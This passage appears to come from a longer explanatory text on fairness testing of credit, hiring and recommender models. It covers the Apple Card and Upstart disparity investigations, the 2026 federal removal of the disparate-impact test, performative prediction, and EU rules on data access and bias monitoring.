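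The New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) describes what followed. The department obtained data on nearly 400,000 New Yorkers who had applied between the launch and the first complaints. It analysed them with regression, which estimates how much an outcome differs between groups when other factors are equal. In its simplest form:

approval = a + b × woman + c × credit characteristics

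Here "woman" is 1 for women and 0 for men, so b is the gap between men and women with the same credit characteristics. The department found that such men and women had similar outcomes. It found no policy of judging women by a different standard. The bank could explain its decision for each person who had complained to the department, citing factors such as credit score, income, debt and missed payments.

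Spouses who share their money often have different credit files. In some couples who complained, only one spouse was named on the mortgage, or one had several cards and the other had one. Many card companies let a customer add a spouse to an account without a credit check, but the Apple Card did not have this option, so each spouse had to apply separately.

The department did criticise how the bank treated its customers. Federal law requires lenders to give reasons when they refuse credit, but not when they approve someone with a low limit. The bank also made new cardholders wait six months before they could appeal, a rule it dropped after the complaints. Apple and Goldman Sachs later published an explanation of the factors they used and started a programme to help rejected applicants qualify. By March 2021 more than 70,000 people had enrolled and nearly 5,000 had been approved.

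Outsiders can't check the main finding because the department published no approval rates, average credit limits or regression results. They can't tell how similar the outcomes were, or whether limits were as close as approvals. The department also did not explain how it identified applicants' sex, which lenders outside the mortgage market usually don't record.

### What a comparison at equal scores leaves out

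Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a card. A lender approves 90% of applicants with high scores and 30% of those with low scores, whatever their sex.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| High scorers | 60 | 40 |
| High scorers approved | 54 | 36 |
| Low scorers | 40 | 60 |
| Low scorers approved | 12 | 18 |
| Total approved | 66 | 54 |

The lender approves 66% of men and 54% of women. The 12-percentage-point gap is the unadjusted disparity, and the impact ratio is 0.82. The adjusted disparity, which compares people with equal scores, is zero. The whole gap arises because a smaller share of women have high scores.

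An adjusted disparity of zero shows that the lender applied the same standard to everyone, but not that it needed this particular score. Another score might predict repayment equally well but rate 55 of the men and 50 of the women as high. With the same approval rules, the lender would then approve 63% of men and 60% of women. The adjusted disparity would again be zero, so that figure alone would give an analyst no reason to prefer the second score.

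Conversely, an unadjusted comparison can miss unequal treatment. Suppose 50 of the men and 80 of the women have high scores. The lender approves men at the same rates as before, but only 70% of high-scoring women and 20% of low-scoring ones. It approves 60% of each sex overall, although it holds women to a stricter standard.

The adjusted comparison was therefore a sensible test of the original accusation, that the bank treated women worse than similar men. It was a weaker test of disparate impact, which also depends on whether the lender could use different criteria. The department also found no evidence of disparate impact, but its report doesn't describe any search for an alternative model. Bakker and colleagues found that American men and women have almost identical average credit scores, so the unadjusted gap may have been small. However, Apple Card applicants may not be typical.

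The New York State Department of Financial Services acknowledged that its findings did not show that women have equal access to credit. It noted that income, assets and credit history often reflect past discrimination, so a lender that lawfully relies on them can still reproduce the effects of that discrimination.

### How Upstart turns risk into a price

Upstart's platform assesses applicants for personal loans from its partner banks. According to Relman Colfax's second report, a machine-learning model first estimates the chance that an applicant will default or repay early, which would cost the lender interest. Pricing software converts these estimates into an annual interest rate. If the rate exceeds the maximum set by every bank the applicant is eligible for, the platform refuses the loan.

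The same difference in estimated risk can therefore lead to a gap in approvals or in prices, depending on the bank's maximum rate. A bank with a low maximum will refuse more high-risk applicants, which widens the approval gap, while one with a high maximum will accept more of them at higher rates, which widens the price gap.

The dispute over Upstart began with its use of information about applicants' education. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that people who had attended minority-serving colleges were charged more than otherwise similar applicants. Upstart disputed this, but in December it reached an agreement with the group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund to let Relman Colfax test the model.

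Before the tests began, Upstart switched from grouping colleges by their students' average admission test scores to grouping them by their graduates' incomes. It also began to compare graduates' incomes at each minority-serving college with the average for such colleges. If graduates earn $40,000 on average at minority-serving colleges and $50,000 at others, a minority-serving college whose graduates earn $44,000 counts the same as a college outside that group whose graduates earn $55,000, because each is 10% above its group's average. The law firm did not test how these changes affected disparities.

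### Measuring the disparity

Relman Colfax organised its main analysis around the three questions in a disparate impact claim: whether there is a disparity, whether a business need justifies the practice, and whether a less discriminatory alternative exists. It measured the disparity with unadjusted figures because adjusting for a credit score, for example, assumes that the lender has no better score to use, which the third question is meant to test.

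The firm investigated further only if a disparity was statistically significant at the 5% level and large enough to matter in practice. For approvals, that meant an impact ratio below 0.90, measured against white applicants, men or people under 62. For interest rates, it meant a gap of more than 0.30 standard deviations.

The approval threshold is stricter than the four-fifths rule. The 0.82 ratio in the example above would satisfy that rule but would lead the firm to look for an alternative. The firm argued that a stricter threshold suits an automated model because a developer can change the model's inputs and predict the results more reliably than an employer can with a hiring test.

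Using a threshold can also help disadvantaged groups. In the firm's hypothetical example, a new model raises the ratio for Black applicants from 0.68 to 0.88 but lowers the ratio for women from 0.99 to 0.98. Without a threshold, the 0.01 drop for women could rule out the new model despite the much larger gain for Black applicants.

The threshold for interest rates seems more lenient. If rates have a standard deviation of six percentage points, a gap of up to 1.8 points falls within the threshold. Someone who borrows $10,000 over three years pays about $330 more at 21.8% than at 20%.

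In data from the first quarter of 2021, Black applicants and women were less likely to be approved than white applicants and men, but only the ratio for Black applicants was below 0.90. Hispanic and Asian applicants and people aged 62 or over had higher approval rates than their comparison groups. In data from a year later, which Relman Colfax reported in September 2022, Hispanic applicants also had a lower approval rate than white applicants, but again only the ratio for Black applicants was below 0.90. No gap in interest rates exceeded 0.30 standard deviations. The public reports omit the exact ratios, so the figure for Black applicants could have been 0.89 or far lower.

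These figures cover only people who met the basic requirements of at least one partner bank, so the disparity came mainly from Upstart's model rather than the banks' own rules. The firm estimated race from names and addresses, as Meta does, but it used the probabilities directly. A person with a 50% chance of being Black and a 50% chance of being white counted as half in each group.

### Testing for close proxies

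The firm also tested for disparate treatment, by checking whether any of the model's inputs were close proxies for a protected trait.

The firm first trained separate models to predict applicants' race, national origin, sex and age from Upstart's inputs. The inputs did not appear to predict race or national origin meaningfully. For sex and age, the firm used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a model finds most members of a group and raises few false alarms. For sex, guessing in proportion to each group's size scored 0.649 and the best model scored 0.748, which the firm did not consider a substantial improvement. For predicting whether an applicant was 62 or over, guessing scored 0.062 and the best model scored 0.557.

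Some inputs were good predictors of age, including the year of an applicant's latest degree. To test whether these inputs helped the model only by indicating age, the firm trained Upstart's model separately on borrowers under 62 and on older borrowers, each time with and without the inputs. An input that only separated older borrowers from younger ones would not improve accuracy within either group. Removing the inputs reduced accuracy by a small but statistically significant amount, so the firm concluded that they were unlikely to be close proxies for age.

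It still recommended some caution with the graduation year. Lenders can limit how much a model learns about age by capping such inputs, for example by treating every account older than ten years as ten years old. Upstart already did something similar and agreed to apply a lower cap to unconventional inputs.

### The search for an alternative model

The firm did not require Upstart to prove a business need, which was the second question. It assumed Upstart could do so because lenders have an obvious interest in predicting default and early repayment.

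To look for alternatives, the firm removed different combinations of inputs, adjusted the model's settings and retrained it many times. After each retraining, the firm measured the disparities and the average prediction error. It would not recommend a model that created a significant disparity for another group, worsened an existing one or predicted risk much less accurately for some groups. It also had to decide how much overall accuracy an alternative could lose.

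Upstart measured accuracy by splitting its loans into equal parts, training the model on all but one and testing it on the part left out, then repeating this until it had tested every part. The error varied between parts. From five such tests, the firm estimated that the average error had a standard error of 10 points on Upstart's confidential scale. If Upstart tested the existing model on similar new data, the average error would have a 68% chance of falling within 10 points of the original figure and a 95% chance of falling within 20.

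The firm focused on two of the alternatives:

| Compared with the existing model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in average error | 4.8 points | 15.3 points |
| Impact ratio for Black applicants | Higher | Higher, and at least 0.90 |
| Number of loans accepted by borrowers | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Expected profit for banks and investors | −3.6% | −12.2% |

Model 2 raised the ratio for Black applicants more than any other model that stayed within 10 points of the existing one, though apparently not to 0.90. It identified defaulters as well as the existing model did, so most of its lost accuracy was probably in predicting early repayment. This matters for borrowers because a model that approves more people by overlooking their risk of default could leave some of them in debt they can't repay. Model 4 missed slightly more defaulters but wrongly labelled fewer good payers as likely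 to default.

The profit figures assume that the existing model's predictions are correct. The firm had evidence that all three models overestimated default, at least for loans from 2017 and early 2018. Some applicants the existing model refused would probably have repaid, but because of selective labels, the calculation leaves out the profit from lending to them.

Relman Colfax concluded that it would probably have recommended Model 2. But Upstart had updated its model before the analysis was finished, so Relman Colfax asked Upstart to apply the same method to later versions. Relman Colfax had also not yet checked whether Model 2 would be less accurate for some groups than for others, which was one of its own conditions. Model 2 is therefore good evidence that a less discriminatory alternative existed, but it was not a finished replacement that Upstart rejected.

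### How much accuracy an alternative may lose

Upstart had adopted nearly all of Relman Colfax's recommendations by the time the firm issued its final report in March 2024. Upstart tested every update and searched for alternatives whenever a significant ratio fell below 0.90, but it used its newest search technique mainly for ratios below 0.80, citing the cost. Upstart and the firm could not agree on how accurate an alternative had to be.

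The firm considered an alternative acceptable if its average error fell within the 68% range of the existing model, which was 10 points in this case. When Upstart releases a model, it accepts that the error may be a few points higher than expected, so the firm argued that Upstart couldn't object to an alternative whose expected error was within the same range.

Upstart preferred to test both models on the same loans and measure the difference directly. It argued that the firm's approach was statistically unsound and would make Upstart's models unacceptably inaccurate. Some banks tolerate a drop of up to 5% on a common measure of accuracy, but Upstart said it could not, because its business depends on offering banks and investors the most accurate predictions possible.

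A small example shows why the two methods disagree. Suppose the errors in five tests are as follows:

| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 | Test 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing model | 100 | 110 | 120 | 130 | 140 | 120 |
| Alternative | 105 | 115 | 125 | 135 | 145 | 125 |

The existing model's average has a standard error of about 7 points, so the alternative's average of 125 falls within the range and the firm would accept it. But the alternative is worse by exactly 5 points in every test. The variation arises because some groups of loans are harder to predict than others, which affects both models equally. Comparing the two models on each test removes that variation and shows that the alternative is less accurate.

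Upstart's method is therefore better at establishing whether an alternative model is less accurate, but it does not establish whether the difference matters. With enough data, a lender can detect a difference too small to affect its business, and some difference is likely because developers optimize the existing model for the chosen measure. The firm warned that a lender insisting on equal accuracy would rarely, if ever, adopt an alternative, and that its testing could become "window-dressing". Upstart replied that its stricter approach can still reduce disparities substantially, but the firm had not verified this.

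The firm supported its view with a test on later loans. It trained a simplified version of the existing model and a less discriminatory alternative on loans made before December 2018. The alternative's error was 8.9 points higher on other loans from the same period, but only 0.4 points higher on loans from early 2019, and it did better on two of five subsets of those later loans. This suggests that a small loss of accuracy in development may nearly disappear once the model is in use. But the firm chose the alternative's inputs using data that included the later loans, which may have made the alternative look better than it was.

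Another problem with the firm's range is that it narrows with more testing, because it depends on how precisely a lender measures its average error. With 15 tests instead of five, the range would have been about 5 points instead of 10, and Model 2 would only just have qualified, although the firm thought this range was probably too narrow because the tests would overlap. The cost of a less accurate model to investors and borrowers doesn't depend on the number of tests, so a limit based on expected losses would be easier to justify. Calculating those losses would still require assumptions about how refused applicants would have behaved.

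No court has settled the question. Under the federal commentary in force at the time, the test was whether the business need could "reasonably be achieved as well" by other means. The firm thought a court would probably accept its reading of those words, but conceded that a court might instead require equal accuracy.

Upstart also proposed a different remedy, a special purpose credit programme, which is a type of scheme that federal law allows for disadvantaged borrowers. It would have offered lower rates to certain groups of applicants based on their neighbourhoods. Relman Colfax and the two advocacy groups declined to help design or endorse it, but took no view on its merits.

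### The 2026 change to federal credit rules

The federal commentary no longer contains the test that Upstart and the law firm were arguing about. Since 1977, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, had stated that Congress intended an "effects test", as developed in *Griggs*, to apply to credit. The new version took effect on 21 July 2026 and treats only intentional discrimination as unlawful. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, a critical account by the National Consumer Law Center, quotes the old and new texts.

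Under the new commentary, lenders may use neutral criteria unless the criteria act as proxies for protected traits and the lender designed or applied them intending to favour or disadvantage people. This test is narrower than the one Relman Colfax used for proxies, which depended on why an input was predictive, not on what the lender intended. A lender that found a large unadjusted disparity and an equally accurate alternative would no longer break the federal regulation by keeping its old model.

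The CFPB, which wrote the rule, reasoned mainly from the text of the act. It concluded that the act does not authorise claims based on effects, and that aligning the regulation with the act mattered more than people's reliance on the old reading. According to Winthrop & Weinstine's *CFPB Finalizes Rule to Eliminate Disparate Impact from Regulation B*, the CFPB also noted that the Supreme Court has not held that every anti-discrimination law allows such claims. Most of the roughly 64,500 comments on the proposal opposed it, according to Husch Blackwell, but the CFPB adopted the rule as proposed.

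Critics also cite the act's wording. It forbids discrimination "on the basis of" protected traits, and NCLC argues that the Supreme Court treated similar language in *Griggs* as covering effects. A 1970s Senate committee report shows that Congress had *Griggs* in mind when it wrote the act, and Congress later amended it several times without rejecting the effects test. But Consumer Finance Monitor, a legal blog, argues that the act lacks the language that usually supports disparate-impact claims and that the Supreme Court's conservative majority may well agree with the CFPB.

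The rule made two other changes, summarised in the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*. The ban on discouraging people from applying now focuses on statements of an intent to discriminate, and lenders may no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies for a special purpose credit programme. NCLC explains that the second change applies to programmes run by for-profit lenders. These lenders therefore have less reason to look for a less discriminatory model and fewer ways to help disadvantaged groups directly.

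Two lawsuits challenge the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations filed the first in the District of Columbia on 27 May 2026 (*Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief*). One of the plaintiffs is BLDS, a statistics company that worked on the Upstart tests, and Relman Colfax is among the plaintiffs' lawyers. The law firm's views on disparate impact are therefore those of a participant in the dispute, although this doesn't affect its measurements.

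The plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case, so lenders have had to follow the new version since July. According to Consumer Finance Monitor, Judge Beryl Howell will receive the last written arguments on 12 January 2027, and the losing side will probably appeal. Rouzer reports that the National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community development groups brought the second case, which challenges the same three changes.

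Borrowers can also ask a court to reject the CFPB's reading in an individual case. Since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright*, courts no longer have to defer to a federal agency's interpretation of an unclear law.

### What housing and state law still cover

The Fair Housing Act remains a separate basis for disparate-impact claims. The Supreme Court upheld such claims in 2015, in a Texas housing case. In January 2026 the federal housing department proposed to repeal its own regulation on disparate impact, but an agency can't overturn the court's decision. The act covers mortgages, home-equity loans and home-improvement loans, but not credit cards or most personal loans, so it would not help someone refused an Apple Card.

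State laws fill part of this gap, and some protect more groups than federal law does. NCLC names California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York as states with strong laws. The New York department that investigated the Apple Card has reminded lenders that a credit decision with a disparate impact may still be unlawful in the state. The federal rule kept the duty to explain refusals but did not extend it to low credit limits.

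In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest Operations, a student loan company. The attorney general alleged that Earnest's model used the average default rate at an applicant's college, which disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants in both approvals and loan terms. Earnest had also automatically refused applicants who were neither citizens nor permanent residents, and had allegedly failed to test its models for unequal effects. The settlement requires the company to test and monitor its models.

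A college's default rate, like the graduate incomes in Upstart's model, can help predict repayment. But both inputs make an applicant's assessment depend partly on what other students did, and college attendance differs by race. Upstart adjusted for this by comparing minority-serving colleges with one another. The Massachusetts case shows that a state can act against a lender for using such an input without proving intent to discriminate. But Earnest settled a year before the federal rule changed, so no court ruled on the allegations.

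## What tests before release can and cannot show

Upstart and Relman Colfax disagreed about how accurate a credit model had to be in tests on past loans. Even a model that does well in such tests can give different results once lenders, employers or platforms use it.

### Applicants who differ from the test data

The simplest reason a test result may not hold after release is that the people a system assesses may not resemble those in the test data. Suppose a résumé tool passes 60% of applicants with an unbroken work history and 20% of those with a career break, whatever their sex. In the test data, 10% of men and 10% of women have had a break, so the tool passes 56% of each. An employer then uses it for a job where 10% of the male applicants and 40% of the female applicants have had a break. The unchanged tool still passes 56% of men but only 44% of women, so the impact ratio falls from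 1.00 to 0.79.

A developer could reduce this problem by reporting separate results for people with and without a break. The employer could then have predicted the 44% from the share of its own applicants in each group. This works only if the developer thought to separate those two groups and the tool treats each group the same way at every employer.

A change in the data can also make a model look better, as in Relman Colfax's test on later loans.

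### Predictions that change what they predict

In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict, as a credit score can by raising a borrower's interest rate. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of later work, describes this as a change in the data caused by using the model. Testing the model on more applicants before release would not reveal this change.

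An ordinary test measures a model's average error on a fixed set of data. Perdomo and colleagues instead write D(θ) for the data that would appear if people acted on model θ, and define

performative risk of θ = average error of model θ on D(θ)

A developer can't measure this before release, because D(θ) doesn't exist yet.

A version of their worked example shows what can happen. Let x be 1 for people with a long credit history and −1 for people with a short one. The model predicts a repayment rate of 0.5 + θx, so a larger θ means a larger predicted gap. The true rate is

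0.5 + 0.2x + 0.2θx

The last term is the effect of the model itself, since people it rates as more likely to repay get cheaper loans. In the lender's records from before it used any model, 70% of people with long credit histories repaid, compared with 30% of those with short ones.

| | Long history: predicted | Long history: repaid | Short history: predicted | Short history: repaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
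| First model, on old records | 70% | 70% | 30% | 30% |
| First model, in use | 70% | 74% | 30% | 26% |
| Retrained once, in use | 74% | 74.8% | 26% | 25.2% |
| Retrained many times, in use | 75% | 75% | 25% | 25% |

The first model is perfectly calibrated on the old records, but it is off by four percentage points for each group once the lender uses it. After retraining, the final model is perfectly calibrated again. However, the lender's use of the model has widened the repayment gap from 40 percentage points to 50, which a regulator who checked only calibration would miss.

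The last model is "performatively stable", meaning that further retraining would not change it, but it isn't the most accurate model possible. A model that predicted 83% and 17% would push actual repayment to 77% and 23%. Its average squared error would be slightly lower (0.183 instead of 0.188), because people are easier to predict when more of them do the same thing. A lender that cared only about accuracy in use would therefore prefer a model that widened the gap further.

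Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining settles on a model if people respond to the model weakly enough and the measure of error has certain mathematical properties. Otherwise it may never settle. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which retraining settles on the model with the largest error once deployed.

Acting on a prediction can also make it wrong. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives the example of predicting an illness in order to prevent it. Similarly, a lender that expects a borrower to miss payments could offer an easier schedule. People may also respond to a model directly, for instance by copying phrases from a job advert into their résumés.

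*When Predictions Shape Reality* claims that such effects occur whenever a prediction concerns people. That seems too strong, because a score nobody sees or acts on can't change anything. When people act on a score, the size of the effect matters most, but the theory doesn't specify it. Perdomo and colleagues tested their method on real data, but they had to assume how people would respond. The experiment on X's feed is better evidence that people do respond, because users who switched the ranking on began to follow different accounts.

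### Recommenders tested on old records

Developers usually test a new recommender on a log of what the old one displayed and what people clicked. They hide some of the clicks and check whether the new ranking would have put those items near the top. This favours rankings that resemble the old one, because people could click only on items the old recommender showed them.

A partial solution is to give more weight to clicks on items that the old system rarely showed:

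estimated clicks per view = average of (clicks × chance of showing the item under the new system ÷ chance under the old system)

Suppose the old system shows each user job A with a 90% chance and job B with a 10% chance. In 1,000 views, A gets 90 clicks and B gets 15. The new system would show A 20% of the time and B 80%, so each click on A counts as 0.22 (20/90) and each click on B as 8 (80/10). The estimate for the new system is 140 clicks, compared with 105 under the old one. But 120 of the 140 come from only 15 real clicks. If B had got ten clicks instead, both totals would have been 100. The method also assumes that people will respond to B as they did before, even if they see it eight times as often, and it can't assess jobs the old system never showed.

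*Recommender Systems* (2023), an introduction to the field, reports that researchers have often found a "weak or missing correlation" between tests on old data and live results. *Offline A/B testing for Recommender Systems* (2018) describes an unusually large comparison of estimates from past data with 39 live tests of a commercial recommender. The live tests covered a few hundred billion recommendations, but each test gives only one pair of results to compare. With 39 pairs, a correlation of 0.5 would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.2 to 0.7, so even this many tests would leave a developer unsure how far to trust the estimates.

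The comparison also used a click-based measure. An estimate of total clicks could be very accurate and still miss a change in which jobs men and women each see.

Hidasi and Czapp (2023), in *Widespread Flaws in Offline Evaluation of Recommender Systems*, point out that companies keep their recommenders private, so outsiders cannot verify the live results. Hidasi and Czapp therefore expect tests on old data to remain the main method in research. They also criticise researchers for copying flawed test designs from earlier papers.

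### Fair parts that combine into an unfair whole

Even if a developer's results hold up in use, the system is usually only one part of a longer process. Dwork and Ilvento (2018), in *Fairness Under Composition*, study what happens when several fair algorithms work together. They mostly use an individual definition of fairness, under which people who are similar for a given task should have similar chances of the favourable outcome.

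Suppose an employer and a grocery service compete to show an advert to a man and a woman who are equally qualified for the job. The employer treats them identically. The grocery service bids more often for the woman because she is likelier to buy groceries, which is fair for its own task. It also pays more, so it wins whenever both bid. The chance that someone sees the job advert is then

(1 − chance that the grocery service bids) × chance that the employer bids

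| | Man | Woman |
|---|---|---|
| Grocery service bids | 10% | 50% |
| Employer bids | 80% | 80% |
| Sees the job advert | 72% | 40% |
| Sees it if the platform first picks one of the two advertisers at random | 40% | 40% |

Dwork and Ilvento prove that for any two tasks on which people differ, and any rule for choosing between competing bids, some pair of fair advertisers will produce an unfair result. The proof doesn't establish how often this happens, but they cite Lambrecht and Tucker's field test of careers adverts as a real case.

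They also propose the remedy in the last row of the table, in which the platform picks an advertiser before asking whether it wants to bid. This removes the gap, but here only by showing the advert to the man less often, and it leaves more advertising space empty. Critics of Meta's system for evening out audiences object to the same kind of levelling down.

A hiring process with several stages can have a similar problem. If women pass both the résumé filter and the interview at 85% of the men's rate, each stage satisfies the four-fifths rule, but the ratio for the whole process is 0.85 × 0.85, or about 0.72, which is below the required 0.8. The order of decisions matters too. A company that interviews people as they apply and hires the first suitable one gives an advantage to anyone who heard about the job early, perhaps from a friend on the staff, even if it judges each candidate fairly.

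Dwork and Ilvento also note that a student cares about getting into at least one college, not about any particular college's decision. The same is true of a job search. If each application has a 5% chance of success for one group and a 4% chance for another, then after ten independent applications, 40.1% of the first group and 33.5% of the second will have an offer. The gap grows from one percentage point to 6.6.

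Parts that seem unfair can also combine into a fair system, because a later stage may make up for an earlier one. Dwork and Ilvento therefore conclude that testing components separately can't safely establish whether the whole system is fair.

### What early tests do well

Some faults are easy to find before release. A developer can check a credit model's list of inputs to make sure race isn't among them. They can also run the same résumé under two names to see whether a model responds to the name, and rerun it unchanged to see whether the scores are stable. Testers could discover that Perspective missed a Hindi insult without watching it moderate a website.

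Waiting for evidence from real use also means some people are harmed first. Suppose an employer's new tool gives interviews to 20% of men and, because of a bias, 16% of equally qualified women. A study would need about 1,440 men and 1,440 women to have an 80% chance of detecting that gap at the usual 5% significance level. By then, about 58 women would have missed an interview because of the tool. A test on old applications might reveal the same bias before anyone misses an interview.

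A failed test is usually more informative than a passed one, because a hiring tool that ignores names may still disadvantage women by penalizing career breaks.

According to *Recommender Systems*, companies routinely use early tests to choose a few promising changes for live testing, which is slower and more expensive. When early results correlate poorly with live results, the tests are less reliable for picking the best version, but they can still rule out obviously bad ones.

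### Trying a system out gradually

One option between a laboratory test and a full release is shadow running, in which a new model scores real applicants but the company hides the scores and keeps making decisions the old way. This would reveal differences between the applicants and the test data, such as the larger number of women with career breaks. It wouldn't reveal any response to the model, because nobody acts on the scores. In the lending example, shadow running would show perfect calibration.

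In a staged release, the company uses the new system for a small share of people and expands it if nothing goes wrong. This limits the harm but makes effects on small groups harder to detect. If 1% of 100,000 applicants go through the new system and 2% of those are Native American, the company has to judge the effect on that group from 20 people. Some effects also appear only at full scale. For example, if a new ranking favors angry posts but only 1% of readers use it, publishers have little reason to write angrier posts.

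A staged release becomes a randomised trial if the small share of people who get the new system first is chosen at random, with everyone else as the comparison group. LinkedIn tested its reordered recruiter search results this way. A typical A/B test takes weeks, which is long enough to count clicks or interviews but not to find out who repays a three-year loan. A lender could randomly offer some borrowers a lower interest rate to measure how much the rate itself affects repayment, but it would have to wait to see whether they repaid.

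Simulation is faster and puts nobody at risk. Howard and colleagues describe platforms that build a copy of their service and fill it with bots that imitate users. A company can use the copy to test a change that it shouldn't try on real people because it might spread dangerous content. The results depend on how well the bots imitate people's reactions, and those reactions are often what the company wants to learn.

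### What it takes to observe real use

Measuring a disparity in a deployed system requires records of the people it rejected as well as those it accepted. Barcelona's employment agency did not keep such records. Howard and colleagues warn that some evaluations need months or years of past data, so a company has to plan for them well in advance.

The analyst must also know people's sex or race. Many companies have never asked for this information, and estimates based on names and addresses can make a disparity look smaller than it is. Finally, the analyst needs a comparison group, such as the users Twitter kept on a chronological timeline.

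Companies control most of this information. In Europe, two laws now give outsiders some access to it and let companies process sensitive data to check for bias.

### Researchers' access to platform data

The EU's Digital Services Act places extra duties on platforms and search engines that at least 10% of the EU's population use each month. *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026) lists Meta, X, Google and LinkedIn among the companies covered, and notes that the European Commission added Reddit, Roblox and ChatGPT in August 2026.

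Article 40 of the act gives researchers two ways to obtain data, according to *Vetted Researcher Data Access* by the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán. They can ask a platform directly for data that is already public, such as posts. Since late 2025 they have also been able to ask a national regulator for "vetted" status, which can give them access to data the platform holds privately. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and publish their results free of charge. Their project must concern systemic risks in the EU, and the data must be necessary and proportionate to the project's purpose.

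Systemic risks include threats to non-discrimination, so researchers could in principle request records of who sees which job adverts on Facebook or which vacancies on LinkedIn. That would be much better than inferring people's race or sex from where they live. But campaign groups such as Global Witness may not count as research organisations. The route covers data that a platform already holds, which might include results of its own experiments, but doesn't give researchers a right to assign users to a different feed. The act doesn't cover the software that ordinary employers and lenders use to assess applicants.

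The results so far are hard to judge. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act in Search Engine Research* (Bruns, 2026) summarises a September talk by the researcher Katrin Weller and describes access under Article 40 of the act as helpful but imperfect. One difficulty is that the act never defines "data". *Regulating a floating signifier* (Annabell, 2026) argues that platforms exploit this by offering aggregated, anonymous datasets they have designed themselves. If a platform supplies only the average number of job adverts shown to men and to women, a researcher can't compare men and women with the same work experience.

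X has been slow to comply. On 16 July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan for meeting the rules on transparency and researchers' access and gave the company six months to carry it out, according to Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência* (2026).

The act also requires these platforms to publish yearly assessments of their own risks, along with reports by outside auditors. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, call the documents lengthy and often hard to understand, and have built a searchable library of them.

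### Sensitive data and monitoring under the AI Act

European data protection law generally bars companies from processing special categories of data, which include race, religion and health but not sex or age. The EU's AI Act makes an exception for detecting and correcting bias. This exception used to cover only the providers of "high-risk" systems, usually the companies that develop them. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the act in July 2026 to also cover the employers, lenders and others who use those systems, as well as providers and users of other AI.

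A company may use sensitive data only if other data, including artificial data, wouldn't work. It must keep the data secure, share them with no one else, record why it needed them, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended. These rules protect applicants' privacy, but they could make it hard for an outside auditor to repeat the analysis, or for the company to check a year later whether the bias has returned.

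The exception is also of limited use to a company that doesn't know its applicants' ethnicity, and it doesn't oblige employers or lenders to check for bias. That duty falls on the providers of high-risk systems. Under *Article 10* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), they must look for possible biases in their data, especially where a system's outputs influence its later inputs, as in the lending example above.

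Hiring and credit systems count as high-risk under the act's Annex III. The amendment postponed the main rules for them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, partly because providers lacked technical standards they could follow to show compliance. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies had missed two deadlines and published only one standard, on quality management.

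The act also requires providers to monitor high-risk systems after release, under a written plan. The Commission was going to set a compulsory template for these plans, but it must now publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before the rules for hiring and credit systems apply. A voluntary template lets providers adapt monitoring to their own products, but it may make the results hard to compare, as New York's audits are.

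These duties may not apply to many existing systems. The rules will cover a system already on the market before December 2027 only if its design changes significantly after that date. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private employer, however, could keep using a tool from 2026 for years without the rules applying to it. It is unclear whether routine retraining would count as a significant change. Redesigning an old tool to remove a bias might bring it under the full rules.

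The amendment does give more help to public bodies that enforce equality law, which can ask the authority that supervises AI systems for a company's documentation. That authority must obtain it from the provider or user where necessary. The documents could help an equality body find out how a hiring or credit system makes decisions, which outsiders could not do for Meta's job adverts.
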